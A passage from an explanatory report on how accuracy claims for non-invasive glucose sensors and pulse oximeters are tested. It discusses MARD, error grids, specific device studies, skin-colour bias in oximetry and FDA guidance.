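Here g is the change in the spectrum that 1 mg/dL of glucose should cause, and Σ is the covariance matrix of everything else that varies. The formula gives more weight to wavelengths where glucose has a strong effect and the background is stable. Suppose 1 mg/dL adds 2 units at one wavelength and 1 unit at another, and the background variation at the two wavelengths is uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 10 units at the first and 1 at the second. The weights are then 0.02 and 0.96, so the model relies almost entirely on the second wavelength despite its weaker glucose signal.

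In Σ, the researchers included the effect of glucose displacing water. Because of this effect, a model can appear to measure glucose by detecting missing water, which any other dissolved substance would also displace. They tested the method on 133 lip spectra from one man with type 1 diabetes, collected over two days. The predictions roughly followed his blood glucose, but not accurately enough for a usable device. They also had to correct an offset on each day using that day's blood readings, which suggests that some drift remained.

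### Phantoms that do contain glucose

A phantom with glucose can show that an instrument detects glucose at all. At the MIT workshop, the South Korean company Apollon reported a correlation of 0.98 between glucose concentration and Raman signals in a tissue phantom, with a coefficient of variation of 0.04%. The workshop summary does not give the range of concentrations, the number of samples or the order of measurement. Without the range, readers can learn little about accuracy from the correlation. If the concentrations had a standard deviation of 167 mg/dL, as in a set from 0 to 500, an r of 0.98 would be consistent with errors of about 34 mg/dL. Without the order, readers can't rule out drift. For example, if the company measured its samples from highest to lowest concentration, a dimming laser could have contributed to the correlation.

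In *Noninvasive Glucose Measurements in Tissue Simulating Phantoms Using a Solid-State Near-Infrared Sensor*, Kauffman, Shakya and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype with 112 small lasers from Rockley Photonics, which employed one of the researchers, Arnold, as a paid consultant. They mixed 49 liquid phantoms from water, salt, detergent, a preservative and plastic beads that scatter light, with seven glucose levels from 0 to 500 mg/dL and seven bead levels. They measured the phantoms in random order over two to three days so that drift was unlikely to correlate with the glucose level.

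The researchers predicted each phantom's glucose value with a PLS model fitted to the other phantoms. The typical error was 7.82 mg/dL, against 6.62 for a commercial laboratory-style spectrometer with about half the noise. When the glucose values were shuffled, the errors rose to 173 and 170 mg/dL, about the same as the standard deviation of the concentrations, so the models did no better than guessing the average.

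This is good evidence that the prototype responds to what changed in the phantoms, but weaker evidence that it responds only to glucose. Apart from the beads, the other ingredients stayed at fixed concentrations, so the model never had to distinguish glucose from another dissolved substance. The researchers also chose the wavelength range and number of factors that gave the lowest error, so the reported error is somewhat optimistic. They expect measurements in living skin to be considerably more complicated.

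Prebeck, Mavroudi and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal evaluation of glucose detection accuracy by spectroscopic mid-infrared optoacoustic sensing*, applied more of the checks. Their device fires laser pulses at wavelengths that glucose absorbs strongly, and the heated sample expands and emits ultrasound. They measured 21 glucose solutions in random order on different days over 12 days. The mean absolute error was 10.4 mg/dL when they calibrated and tested on the same day, and 11.8 mg/dL when they trained on four days and tested on others, so drift between days added little error.

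They then made 60 samples from 12 background mixtures of albumin (a blood protein), fat and lactate, each with five glucose levels. The error rose to 20.5 mg/dL when the model was tested on a mixture it had not been trained on. Scrambling the data one wavelength at a time reduced accuracy most near two of glucose's absorption bands, although the other ingredients also absorb there.

The new mixtures only recombined levels of albumin, fat and lactate that were already in the model's training samples. At the MIT workshop, Arnold called background variation the main obstacle to measuring glucose in people and said that a successful calibration has to capture all its sources. Three added ingredients in a uniform liquid account for only a small part of the variation in skin.

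## Glucose meters that read through the skin

People with diabetes usually measure glucose in a drop of blood from a finger, or wear a continuous monitor with a thin filament that sits just under the skin. A sensor that needed only light would avoid both the finger prick and the filament. Developers test these sensors on phantoms and then on people, and usually summarise the results from people with the mean absolute relative difference (MARD) and the share of readings in zones A and B of an error grid.

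### MARD and the consensus error grid

The mean absolute relative difference (MARD) is the average size of the error as a percentage of the reference value:

MARD = (100% / n) × sum of ( |device − reference| / reference )

Continuous monitors now on sale have a mean absolute relative difference (MARD) of roughly 8% to 10%. MARD divides each error by the reference value, so an error of 20 mg/dL counts as 33% when the true value is 60 and as 7% when it is 300. The same device therefore tends to have a lower MARD in a study with many high readings.

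MARD also ignores what a patient would do with a wrong reading, which is the purpose of an error grid. The consensus error grid plots each device reading against the reference and divides the chart into five zones, with boundaries that come from a survey of 100 physicians. An error in zone A would not change treatment. In zone B it would change treatment but have little or no effect on the patient. In zone C it would probably affect the patient, in zone D it could be a significant medical risk, and in zone E it could be dangerous. The grid has one version for type 1 diabetes and one for type 2. Here are five invented readings on the type 1 version, in mg/dL:

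| Reference | Device | Relative difference | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78 | 30% | A |
| 60 | 100 | 67% | C |
| 120 | 132 | 10% | A |
| 120 | 210 | 75% | B |
| 300 | 150 | 50% | B |

The MARD of these five readings is 46%, yet four of them are in zones A and B. Zone B is very wide, extending up to about 226 when the true value is 120.

### Accuracy criteria for meters and monitors

The international standard for home glucose meters, ISO 15197:2013, and the FDA set limits on individual errors, not on MARD:

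| Device | Source | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Home meter | ISO 15197:2013 | 95% of readings within 15 mg/dL of the reference (below 100 mg/dL) or within 15% (100 and above), and 99% in zones A and B |
| Home meter | FDA guidance, 2020 | 95% within 15% and 99% within 20%, at all concentrations |
| Hospital meter | FDA guidance, 2020 | 95% within 12 mg/dL (below 75 mg/dL) or 12% (75 and above), and 98% within 15 mg/dL or 15% |
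| Integrated continuous monitor | US regulation 21 CFR 862.1355 | More than 87% within 20% overall, with separate limits for low, middle and high readings |

An integrated continuous monitor is one that can send its readings to other equipment, such as an insulin pump. More than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL must be within 15 mg/dL of the blood value. At higher readings the margin is 15% of the blood value, and more than 70% of readings between 70 and 180 and more than 80% of those above 180 must fall within it. These percentages apply to the lower end of a confidence interval, so a small study has to do better than the limit to pass. A monitor also fails if it ever shows less than 70 when the blood value is above 180, or more than 180 when the blood value is below 70.

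If a device has no bias and its percentage errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is the MARD divided by 0.8. A device with a MARD of 14.6% then has 59% of its readings within 15% of the reference and 73% within 20%. To get 95% of readings within 15%, as a home meter must, it would need a MARD of about 6%.

### A Raman device tested during a glucose drink test

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subcutaneous depth-selective spectral imaging with mμSORS enables noninvasive glucose monitoring*, tested a Raman device at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. It shines a laser on the pad at the base of the thumb and collects the scattered light. The upper skin gives little useful glucose signal, and its natural glow under the laser hides the signal from deeper skin. Light that emerges further from the beam has, on average, travelled deeper, so the researchers arranged optical fibres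 in five rings, from the centre of the beam to 0.2 mm away. The outer rings collect more light from the dermis, the deeper layer that contains small blood vessels.

The first study had 35 participants, 20 of them with type 2 diabetes. After fasting overnight, they drank a glucose solution, and over the next five hours staff took blood from a vein 12 times while the device recorded spectra. The researchers fitted partial least squares models, tested each participant with a model trained on the other 34, and got the best results from the ring 0.15 mm from the beam. This model's wavelength weights lined up with the main peaks of glucose, but its MARD was 28.0%.

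The second study had 230 participants, 200 of them with type 2 diabetes, and measured both hands. The researchers combined the rings at 0.10 and 0.15 mm. For cross-validation, they divided the participants into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested every group. They also trained a model on the first 200 participants recruited and tested it on the last 30. Both splits were subject-wise, and neither model needed calibration for the individual user.

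| | 35 people | 230 people, cross-validation | 30 people held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of spectrum and blood value | 415 | 5,308 | 690 |
| MARD | 28.0% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Readings in zone A | – | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Readings in zones A and B | – | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The 690 test pairs come from only 30 people, and each blood sample counts twice, once for each hand. Individual MARDs ranged from 7.6% to 26.5%, with three above 22%. With the person as the unit of analysis, the 95% confidence interval for the average MARD is about 13% to 16%. A buyer would not know in advance whether the device's average error on them would be closer to 8% or 26%.

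The errors were fairly even across glucose levels. The researchers divided the range into 28 steps of 18 mg/dL (1 mmol/L), and in the test group the MARD was below 20% in 26 of them. Birkenfeld and Ntziachristos (2025), in *A future without needles*, a commentary published with the study, note that accuracy was worse at 72 mg/dL and below. Errors there are especially serious because low glucose can make a person lose consciousness within hours. The study also had little data in that range. All readings below 70 mg/dL came from the 30 healthy volunteers, and the study had no participants with type 1 diabetes, who are especially prone to low glucose.

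Glucose in skin lags behind glucose in blood, so Zhang and colleagues compared the device's estimates with earlier blood values, which they read from a smooth curve drawn through each participant's laboratory measurements. They tried every delay from 0 to 25 minutes and kept the one that gave the smallest error, which was 13 minutes. The MARD of 14.6% therefore describes how well the device estimates blood glucose 13 minutes ago. If glucose rises steadily from 144 to 252 mg/dL in an hour, a perfect estimate of the value 13 minutes ago is about 23 mg/dL below the current value. The laser measurement takes another 8 minutes. Commercial monitors also have a lag, but their accuracy studies normally compare them with blood drawn at the same time, so their reported error includes it.

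The device is the size of a desktop computer. One of the researchers owns shares in the company that holds the patents. Zhang and colleagues found that including skin colour in the model did not improve it much. However, they tested only in China, and Birkenfeld and Ntziachristos call for validation on a wider range of skin colours. Ntziachristos works on a competing optical method.

### A correlation of 0.97 from ten averages

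In the 35-person study, whose MARD was 28%, the height of the main glucose peak correlated with blood glucose at 0.94 to 0.97 in the three outer rings. The correlations were this high because the researchers sorted the 415 spectra by blood glucose into ten groups, averaged the spectra in each group, and correlated the ten average peak heights with ten glucose levels.

Averaging cancels much of the error that would affect a single reading, and because the groups follow the order of glucose, the averages still cover almost the full range of concentrations. If r is the correlation for single readings and each group contains n of them with independent errors, then

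r of the averages = r / √( r² + (1 − r²) / n )

Averaging about 42 readings per group raises a single-reading correlation of 0.40 to 0.94, and one of 0.53 to 0.97. The peak height in a single spectrum may therefore account for only 16% to 28% of the variation in glucose. The true figure could be higher, because readings from the same person share errors, and averaging removes less of a shared error.

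The averages are still useful for comparing depths, which is why Zhang and colleagues used them. The correlation was only 0.63 at the centre of the beam and 0.85 in the next ring, which supports the idea that the useful signal comes from deeper skin. But a patient gets one reading at a time, and the 0.97 correlation was calculated from averages.

### How a display stuck on one number would score

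Developers often present a high share of readings in zones A and B as evidence of accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues call these zones "clinically acceptable". One way to check whether a high share shows accuracy is to estimate how a broken device would score. None of the glucose studies discussed here reports such an estimate, but Zhang and colleagues give enough information about their participants to make a rough one.

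Before the drink, the 200 participants with type 2 diabetes had an average glucose of 153 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 39 and a range from 87 to 321. On the type 1 grid, a device with no working sensor that always showed 153 would be in zone A when the true value was between about 124 and 181, and in zone A or B when it was between about 89 and 316. Its readings would therefore be in zones A and B for all but the few people at the very ends of the range. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, about 53% of its readings would be in zone A, and its MARD would be about 20%.

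A display stuck at 110 does even better on healthy volunteers, because it falls in zones A and B for any true value from 70 to 232. A healthy person's glucose nearly always stays in that range, even after a sugary drink.

Zhang's device may still be better than a stuck display, because its 82% in zone A came from whole sessions, in which glucose varied far more than before the drink, and its weights resembled the glucose spectrum. A tougher comparison would be a rule that showed the average glucose of other patients at the same minute. Everyone in the study took the drink at the start, so this rule would follow the rise and fall without any sensor. To show how much the laser adds, the researchers would have to report the rule's MARD and zone A share alongside the device's.

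ISO 15197 requires 99% of readings to fall in zones A and B, and makes this harder to achieve by fixing the mix of samples. Of the samples, 5% must be at or below 50 mg/dL, 15% between 50 and 80, and 5% above 400. The display stuck at 153 would be outside zones A and B on all of these, so it could score at most 75%. Studies of new optical devices rarely follow that mix, so a 99% score in them is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

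Zone B may also be too lenient for people who take insulin. If a person's glucose is 120 mg/dL and their device shows 210, the reading falls in zone B. But if they inject enough insulin to lower their glucose by 90, they will end up at about 30, which is an emergency.

### Twelve percent looking back, twenty percent looking ahead

The German company DiaMonTech uses an infrared laser, tuned to wavelengths that glucose absorbs, to heat the skin slightly, and a second beam to detect the heat at the surface. The company has reported two accuracy figures for this method, and Kang and colleagues include both in their summary of the 2024 MIT workshop.

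In the first study, which was retrospective, the researchers analysed the data after collecting all of it. In 100 volunteers the MARD was about 12%, with 99.1% of readings in zones A and B. In the second, which was prospective, the researchers calibrated the device for each of 36 people with three blood readings, then followed its accuracy for up to ten days. The MARD was about 20%.

By the bell-curve rule, a MARD of 12% means that 68% of readings fall within 15% of the reference, and a MARD of 20% means that only 45% do. Researchers doing a retrospective analysis can adjust the model until it fits the readings they already have, whereas in a prospective study they calibrate first. That calibration must then stay accurate despite changes in the skin, the instrument and how the person places a finger on it. The two studies also differed in their participants and calibration, so the retrospective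 design may not explain the whole gap.

Even the prospective figure may be slightly optimistic. *Workshop on Noninvasive Glucose Monitoring 2025* (Kang, Causey and colleagues, 2026) reports a MARD of 20.7% in the first session and 19.6% in the second, using the best of four algorithms that the company had tried. Choosing the algorithm after seeing the results amounts to tuning on the test data.

DiaMonTech's chief scientist, Werner Mäntele, compared the result with early continuous monitors that the FDA had cleared for adjunctive use, meaning that users had to confirm a reading with a finger prick before acting on it. The comparison is fair, but it only supports a device that patients use in addition to finger pricks, which is much less useful than one that replaces them. Mäntele also concluded that one calibration was valid for a week or more. The similar errors in the two sessions are consistent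 with that, although considerable drift could go undetected with an error of 20%. Because a calibrated device already contains information about its user's usual glucose, the company should compare it with a rule that repeats the average of the three calibration readings.

### A calibrated Raman device at home

Most of these tests took place in clinics, where staff position the hand and watch the instrument. *Accurate Post-Calibration Predictions for Noninvasive Glucose Measurements in People*, which used a separate model for each participant, tested a portable Raman device in conditions closer to daily use. Its 160 participants, all with diabetes, used the device at home for at least 15 days after calibration. The researchers found that accuracy did not depend on age, sex or skin colour.

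The researchers emphasise a MARD of 14.3% and 99.8% of readings in zones A and B, but these figures come only from a subset of participants with type 2 diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes usually have larger and faster swings in glucose, including more lows, so a good result in type 2 diabetes may not carry over to them.

The home device's MARD of 14.3% matches the cross-validation figure that Zhang and colleagues reported, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The home device had to be fitted to each person first, which makes the task easier, but that person then operated it for two weeks, which makes it harder. Zhang's device needed no fitting, but hospital staff operated it, and only for a few hours per participant.

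Developers are trying to shorten the calibration. *Calibration and performance of a Raman-based device for non-invasive glucose monitoring* describes a device that starts from a model trained on earlier patients and needs only ten readings from the new user. In 50 people with type 2 diabetes, it had a MARD of 12.8%, with every reading in zones A and B. A later analysis of the same data suggests that six calibration readings might be nearly as good. The study shows that the shorter calibration works under supervision in a clinic, but not yet that it lasts at home. A MARD of 12.8% corresponds to about 79% of readings within 20% of the reference, below the 87% that the FDA requires of integrated monitors.

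### One volunteer and two commercial monitors

In December 2025, Bresci, Kim and colleagues at MIT and the company Apollon described a more compact Raman device in *Band-Pass Raman Spectroscopy Unlocks Compact Point-of-Care Noninvasive Continuous Glucose Monitoring*. Their method uses an infrared laser at an angle to the skin and corrects the glucose signal with other parts of the same spectrum. They tested it on phantoms and then on one healthy volunteer, and compared the volunteer's readings with those of two commercial monitors. MIT News presented the device as a possible replacement for finger pricks.

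Comparing a new device with two established glucose monitors on one person is a reasonable next step after testing it on a phantom. The comparison can show that the signal from that person's skin rose and fell with glucose on the day of the test. Using two monitors also shows how much disagreement to expect even between established products, so a new device that differs from each of them by about the same amount is doing well on that person.

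A study of one healthy volunteer cannot show how accurate the device is on anyone else. Accuracy in the Shanghai study varied widely from person to person, and testing a single volunteer gives no estimate of that variation. It also gives few very low or high readings. The Raman device and the commercial monitors all measure glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. If they lag by the same amount, comparing them will not reveal the lag.

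A test on several people with diabetes, with blood samples as the reference, would answer most of these objections. Kang and colleagues report that Apollon was planning further small trials at the time of the 2025 workshop, but with healthy participants.

### Watches and rings

Online shops sell watches and rings that supposedly measure glucose through the skin. On 21 February 2024, in a safety notice titled *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose Levels*, the FDA told consumers not to buy or use them. It said that dozens of companies made these products and that it had not authorised any watch or ring to measure glucose on its own. A wrong reading could lead someone to take too much insulin, which can cause confusion, coma or death within hours. The warning does not cover watches that only display readings from an authorised sensor under the skin.

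The FDA does not appear to have authorised such a device since then. A speaker at the November 2025 workshop said that no non-invasive glucose device had FDA clearance, and *Non-Invasive Glucose Monitoring* (Budhraja, 2026) still found none in September 2026. Glucose tracking on Samsung's watches was still a rumour in June 2026, according to *Samsung Galaxy Watch Blood Sugar Tracking* (Gonzales, 2026).

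Some FDA-authorised products sound similar but enter the skin. Fierce Biotech's *Biolinq's color-coded glucose sensor patch nets FDA clearance* describes a "needle-free" patch for people with type 2 diabetes, whose tiny sensors sit in the top layers of the skin. In August 2026 the FDA authorised the Libre Duo, a ten-day wearable monitor that tracks glucose and ketones (acids that build up when the body lacks insulin). Neither device is a watch or a ring.

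Europe has been more permissive. DiaMonTech's tabletop device received a CE mark in 2019, before the prospective study that found a MARD of about 20%. An earlier Raman device, the C8 MediSensor, also had European approval, but *Blood glucose monitoring devices for type 1 diabetes* records that it disappeared for lack of funding and was never approved in the United States.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance in effect since 6 January 2026, gives makers in the United States another way to sell a glucose estimate. The agency may treat a non-invasive product that estimates glucose as a wellness product, which it does not intend to review before sale. The maker must intend the estimate only for wellness, and may not mention diseases or diagnostic thresholds, advise on treatment, or present the product as a substitute for an authorised meter. Products that pierce the skin do not qualify,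 nor do products whose technology could be unsafe without specific controls. The guidance gives laser risks as an example, which may exclude Raman devices but not a watch with ordinary light-emitting diodes.

If the product shows values that resemble clinical ones, the maker has to validate them. The FDA's guidance gives the maker's own testing and published studies as examples of acceptable validation, but it sets no accuracy limit and doesn't specify what mix of glucose levels to test. A maker could test a watch on healthy volunteers after lunch and report that nearly all its readings fell in zones A and B, but a display that always showed 110 mg/dL would get a similar result.

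## Pulse oximeter error limits and skin colour

Hospitals have relied for decades on pulse oximeters, light-based sensors that usually clip onto a fingertip. They estimate how much of the haemoglobin in arterial blood is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that transports oxygen, and in healthy people at rest at least 95% of it is usually carrying oxygen. Doctors call the oximeter's estimate SpO2 and the value from a blood sample SaO2. They use SpO2 to decide who needs extra oxygen, so a reading that is a few points too high can delay treatment.

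### From two light signals to a percentage

The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger, typically at wavelengths of 660 and 940 nanometres. As the FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, explains, haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs more infrared and lets more red through, and haemoglobin without oxygen does the opposite. Skin, bone and veins absorb a steady amount of light, while arterial blood absorbs more at each heartbeat. The device therefore compares the size of the pulse in the two colours:

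R = (red pulse / steady red signal) / (infrared pulse / steady infrared signal)

If the red signal dips by 1% at each beat and the infrared by 2%, R is 0.5.

Tissue scatters the two colours differently, so physics alone does not convert R into an accurate percentage. Manufacturers lower volunteers' blood oxygen, record R alongside blood samples, and fit a curve to the results. A common textbook approximation is SpO2 = 110 − 25R, which gives 97.5% when R is 0.5 and 85% when R is 1. The curve is much simpler than the trained models in newer sensors, but like them it may be less accurate for people who differ from those who supplied the data.

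According to the FDA, the ratio R does not seem to cancel the effect of skin colour completely. In theory it should, because melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs a fixed share of the light and so shrinks the pulse and the steady signal by the same factor. One likely reason for the difference is that the lamps emit a band of wavelengths rather than a single one. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the red band more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood is shifted slightly towards the infrared. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of that light, which lowers R and raises the reading.

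Suppose that at a true saturation of 88%, R is 0.88 in people with light skin and 0.80 in people with dark skin. With the textbook curve, the device shows 88% for the first group and 90% for the second. Adding more people with dark skin to the calibration study shifts the curve but doesn't close this gap, because the device's only input is R, which doesn't identify the patient's group. If half the volunteers have dark skin, the device shows about 87% for light skin and 89% for dark skin.

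Better hardware could supply that information. The FDA lists extra wavelengths that measure melanin directly, and detectors at several distances from the lamp, which reduce the influence of the upper skin much as the outer fibre rings did in the Shanghai glucose device. Lasers or other narrow-band light sources would reduce the wavelength shift. A device could also withhold its reading when the pulse is weak.

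### Lowering the oxygen of healthy volunteers

To test a finished oximeter, researchers run a controlled desaturation study. They place a catheter in an artery of a healthy volunteer, who breathes a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. They reduce the oxygen in steps, wait at each step until the saturation is stable, and then draw blood and record the oximeter's reading. A laboratory CO-oximeter measures SaO2 in the blood. The steps cover saturations from 100% down to 70%. Researchers could not easily cover this range in patients, who are rarely stable at very low saturations and usually get oxygen when they reach them.

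The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends that the accuracy study exclude anyone whose data were used to fit the calibration curve. This applies a subject-wise split to a device with a single input.

Makers also have functional testers, artificial fingers or circuits that send the oximeter a simulated pulse. A tester can check the alarms, the pulse rate, and whether a monitor displays the value the sensor module sent. It cannot show that the SpO2 value is accurate, because it plays back a chosen R and checks that the device converts it to the percentage on the maker's curve, so the device still passes if the curve is wrong for some people. A phantom finger with coloured liquid pulsing through it has a similar limitation, since its builder decides how the "skin" scatters light. The FDA follows the international oximeter standard, ISO 80601-2-61, in treating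 functional testers as unsuitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy.

The draft makes an exception for weak pulses. If a maker claims that its oximeter works in people with poor circulation, the draft accepts a functional tester, which simulates a finger, as one way to check SpO2 at a pulse of about 0.3% of the steady signal. This exception is odd because, according to the 2024 briefing, a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found that differences between racial groups occurred when the pulse was weak, below about 1% of the signal. The simulated finger is therefore least informative at weak pulses, where skin colour seems to have the largest effect.

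### What Arms hides

Makers summarise a desaturation study with the accuracy root mean square, or Arms:

Arms = √( sum of (SpO2 − SaO2)² / n )

Here n is the number of paired readings. The FDA says recently cleared oximeters typically have an Arms of 2 to 3 percentage points. This generally means that about 66% of readings in the study were within 2 or 3 points of the blood value and about 95% were within 4 to 6 points.

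The square of Arms is the squared bias plus the squared standard deviation (SD) of the differences. A device that reads 2 points too high on average, with an SD of 2, has an Arms of √(4 + 4) = 2.8, which is below the usual limit of 3. So does a device that reads 2 points too low, and so does one with no bias and more scatter. The last row of this table shows how often each would display 92% or more for a patient who is really at 87%, if the errors follow a bell curve:

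| | Reads high | No bias | Reads low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| SD of differences | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Arms | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Limits of agreement | −1.9 to 5.9 | −5.5 to 5.5 | −5.9 to 1.9 |
| Shows 92% or more at a true 87% | 7% | 4% | 0.02% |

The device that reads low and the device that reads high have the same Arms. A nurse would much prefer the one that reads low, because it would almost never hide a dangerous value, though it would cause some unnecessary concern.

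Pooling readings from different people hides errors in the same way. Suppose a manufacturer tests ten volunteers, two of whom have dark skin, and takes 20 readings from each. The device reads 3.5 points too high on average in the two volunteers with dark skin and has no bias in the other eight, and the SD is 2 in both groups. Arms is 2.0 for the eight and 4.0 for the two. The pooled figure is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16.25) = 2.5, which passes. Even if the device read 5 points too high in the two, the pooled Arms would be exactly 3.0.

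### Missed low oxygen in hospital patients

In December 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how often pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen in patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which most doctors would find acceptable, the true saturation, measured in blood samples, was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. Undark, a science magazine, also cites a study in which Black patients with COVID-19 were less likely than White patients to be prescribed dexamethasone, a potentially life-saving drug.

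Hospital records of this kind have several weaknesses. They list race, which is a poor measure of skin colour. Staff may have noted the oximeter reading minutes before or after drawing the blood, when the patient's oxygen level was different. The rates also depend on how many patients in each group truly had low oxygen, just as the share of flagged wristband wearers who had hypertension depended on how common hypertension was. A group of sicker patients would have more missed cases even if the oximeter were equally accurate in everyone.

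Desaturation studies avoid these problems because researchers control the oxygen level. Some of them also found differences by skin colour, especially at low saturations, which agrees with the hospital evidence but does not show how large the effect is in patients. In 2022 the FDA funded two prospective studies to measure that effect, one in adults at UCSF and one in children at Stanford University. Both use simultaneous readings and measure skin colour with an instrument, according to the agency's web page *Pulse Oximeters*.

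A study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found a related problem in diagnosing sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Staff often count a drop in airflow only if SpO2 also falls by a set amount. This oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black than in White participants, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

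An oximeter understates a fall in oxygen if its readings are too high by a growing margin as saturation drops, as in the desaturation studies. For example, an oximeter that reads 1 point too high at 95% and 3 points too high at 90% shows a 5-point fall as 3 points. A constant bias would not have this effect, because it cancels when staff subtract one reading from another. The comparison cannot rule out that oxygen really falls less in some people when their airflow drops, so the oximeter may not account for the whole 20%.

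### What the FDA recommended in 2013 and proposed in 2025

The current advice to makers is the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013). The agency published the draft of its replacement on 7 January 2025.

| | 2013 guidance | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Paired readings | 200 or more | 3,000 or more |
| Volunteers with dark skin | 2, or 15% if that is more | At least 25% in each of three skin tone groups |
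| Measure of skin colour | None specified | Monk Skin Tone scale, and colour measured by an instrument |
| Limit on Arms | 3.0 for finger clips and wraps, 3.5 for ear clips and reflectance sensors | Below 3 for every type, including the upper end of the 95% confidence interval |
| Limit on differences between groups | None | Below 1.5 points when SaO2 is above 85%, and below 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

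The Monk scale is a chart of ten skin tones, which staff compare with the volunteer's forehead. The draft divides it into tones 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. For an objective measure, staff use an instrument that records how light the skin is (L\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white) and how yellow it is (b\*). They combine the two into the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan( (L\* − 50) / b\* ), in degrees

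Skin with an L\* of 70 and a b\* of 15 has an ITA of 53°, and skin with an L\* of 30 and a b\* of 12 has an ITA of −59°. At least half the volunteers in the darkest Monk group should have an ITA of −50° or lower at the forehead. Staff also measure skin colour under the sensor's lamp, because a finger can be lighter or darker than the forehead.

The maker then has to pass three tests. Arms must be below 3. The largest difference in bias between any two Monk groups must be within the limits in the table. The same limits apply to the difference in bias across a 100-degree change in ITA under the sensor, which the maker estimates with a statistical model. The device in the example above, which read 3.5 points too high in people with dark skin, would pass the Arms test but fail the group difference test.

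A device that reads 2 points too high in everyone could pass all three criteria, because its error does not differ between groups. If a quarter of the variance in its errors comes from differences between people, the confidence interval for its Arms of 2.8 would reach about 2.96 in a study of 150 volunteers with 20 readings each. In a study of ten volunteers, the interval would reach about 3.3 and the device would fail, because the estimate would be less precise.

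Comparing groups is the main reason for needing more people. If volunteers' average errors have an SD of 1 point, the difference between two groups of n people has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(2/n) points. With three people per group, this is 1.6 points, which exceeds the 1.5-point limit, so even a device that performs equally in both groups could not pass. With 50 per group, it is 0.4 points.

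Other parts of the draft are meant to prevent flattering results. The FDA wants makers to analyse everyone they enrolled and to report how many pairs of readings are incomplete. It also wants two versions of the Bland-Altman plot, one against the average of SpO2 and SaO2 and one against SaO2 alone. Asking for both is sensible, since people disagree about which to use and the CO-oximeter is a much more precise reference than a blood pressure cuff. A further plot, of inverse predictions, shows the range in which the true saturation probably lies for a given displayed reading, which is what a nurse at the bedside needs.

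### Criticism of the draft

In a commentary for the *JAMA* network of journals, Michael Lipnick of UCSF's hypoxia laboratory and his colleagues called the draft a significant improvement but listed many faults. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reprints their argument.

They object most to the fixed number of 150 volunteers. They expect that only one or two manufacturers could soon complete a study of that size, because few laboratories can run desaturation studies. The market might shrink, prices might rise, and manufacturers might test new models instead of the ones hospitals already own. They would prefer an adaptive study, which starts smaller and grows only if the results are uncertain. The FDA mentions this option but gives no minimum size.

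The arithmetic partly supports them. For a device whose error varies little from person to person, 25 people per group would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.6 points, well within the 1.5-point limit. For a device with twice the variation, the uncertainty would still be 0.8 points with 50 people per group. A single group size for all devices would be larger than the first needs and may be barely enough for the second.

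They object that the skin colour rules apply the objective threshold to only half of the darkest group, and that volunteers are still sorted into groups by a person's judgement of a colour chart. A study could therefore meet the quotas with only 12.5% of its volunteers, about 19 out of 150, having dark skin by measurement. They recommend defining all three groups by individual typology angle (ITA), which is calculated from measured skin colour. They also point out that the limits on group differences rest on preliminary data from one or two oximeters.

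The most serious criticism is that makers often warm volunteers' hands for the test, which increases blood flow and strengthens the pulse. Some data suggest that warming can hide differences in accuracy between skin colours, which fits the UCSF finding about weak pulses. The draft asks makers to report pulse strength but does not stop them from warming hands. A device that passed on 150 warm, healthy people may read quite differently on a patient in shock, whose fingers are cold. Lipnick and colleagues suggest making the laboratory study more like clinical conditions. They do not think trials in patients are the easiest remedy, because stable low oxygen is rare in well-equipped hospitals.

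The draft does not oblige makers to act, and they were slow to respond to the 2013 guidance. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reports that 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained at least one term, up from 4.1% before the guidance. The summaries include only part of what makers submit, so some companies may have tested a range of skin colours without mentioning it there, but doctors choosing an oximeter could not have known this.

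The FDA has not finalised its draft guidance on pulse oximeters, so its 2013 advice to test on ten volunteers still applies. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the document as "under construction", below both priority tiers. Taylor reported that on 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to the second tier for fiscal 2027.

If the final version keeps the draft's terms, makers of existing oximeters could submit new data on skin colour without changing the device, and the FDA would aim to review the data within 30 days. According to Undark, the agency also proposes to publish a list of the oximeters that pass. The new tests would not apply to oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which include most oximeters sold without a prescription. A few over-the-counter models are cleared for medical use. Masimo's MightySat Medical was the first, in February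 2024.

### Who takes part in tests of consumer wearables

Smartwatches and fitness bands also estimate SpO2, pulse rate and other vital signs by shining light into the skin. *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies…* (Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 186 studies that compared such devices with a reference. The median study had 30 participants.

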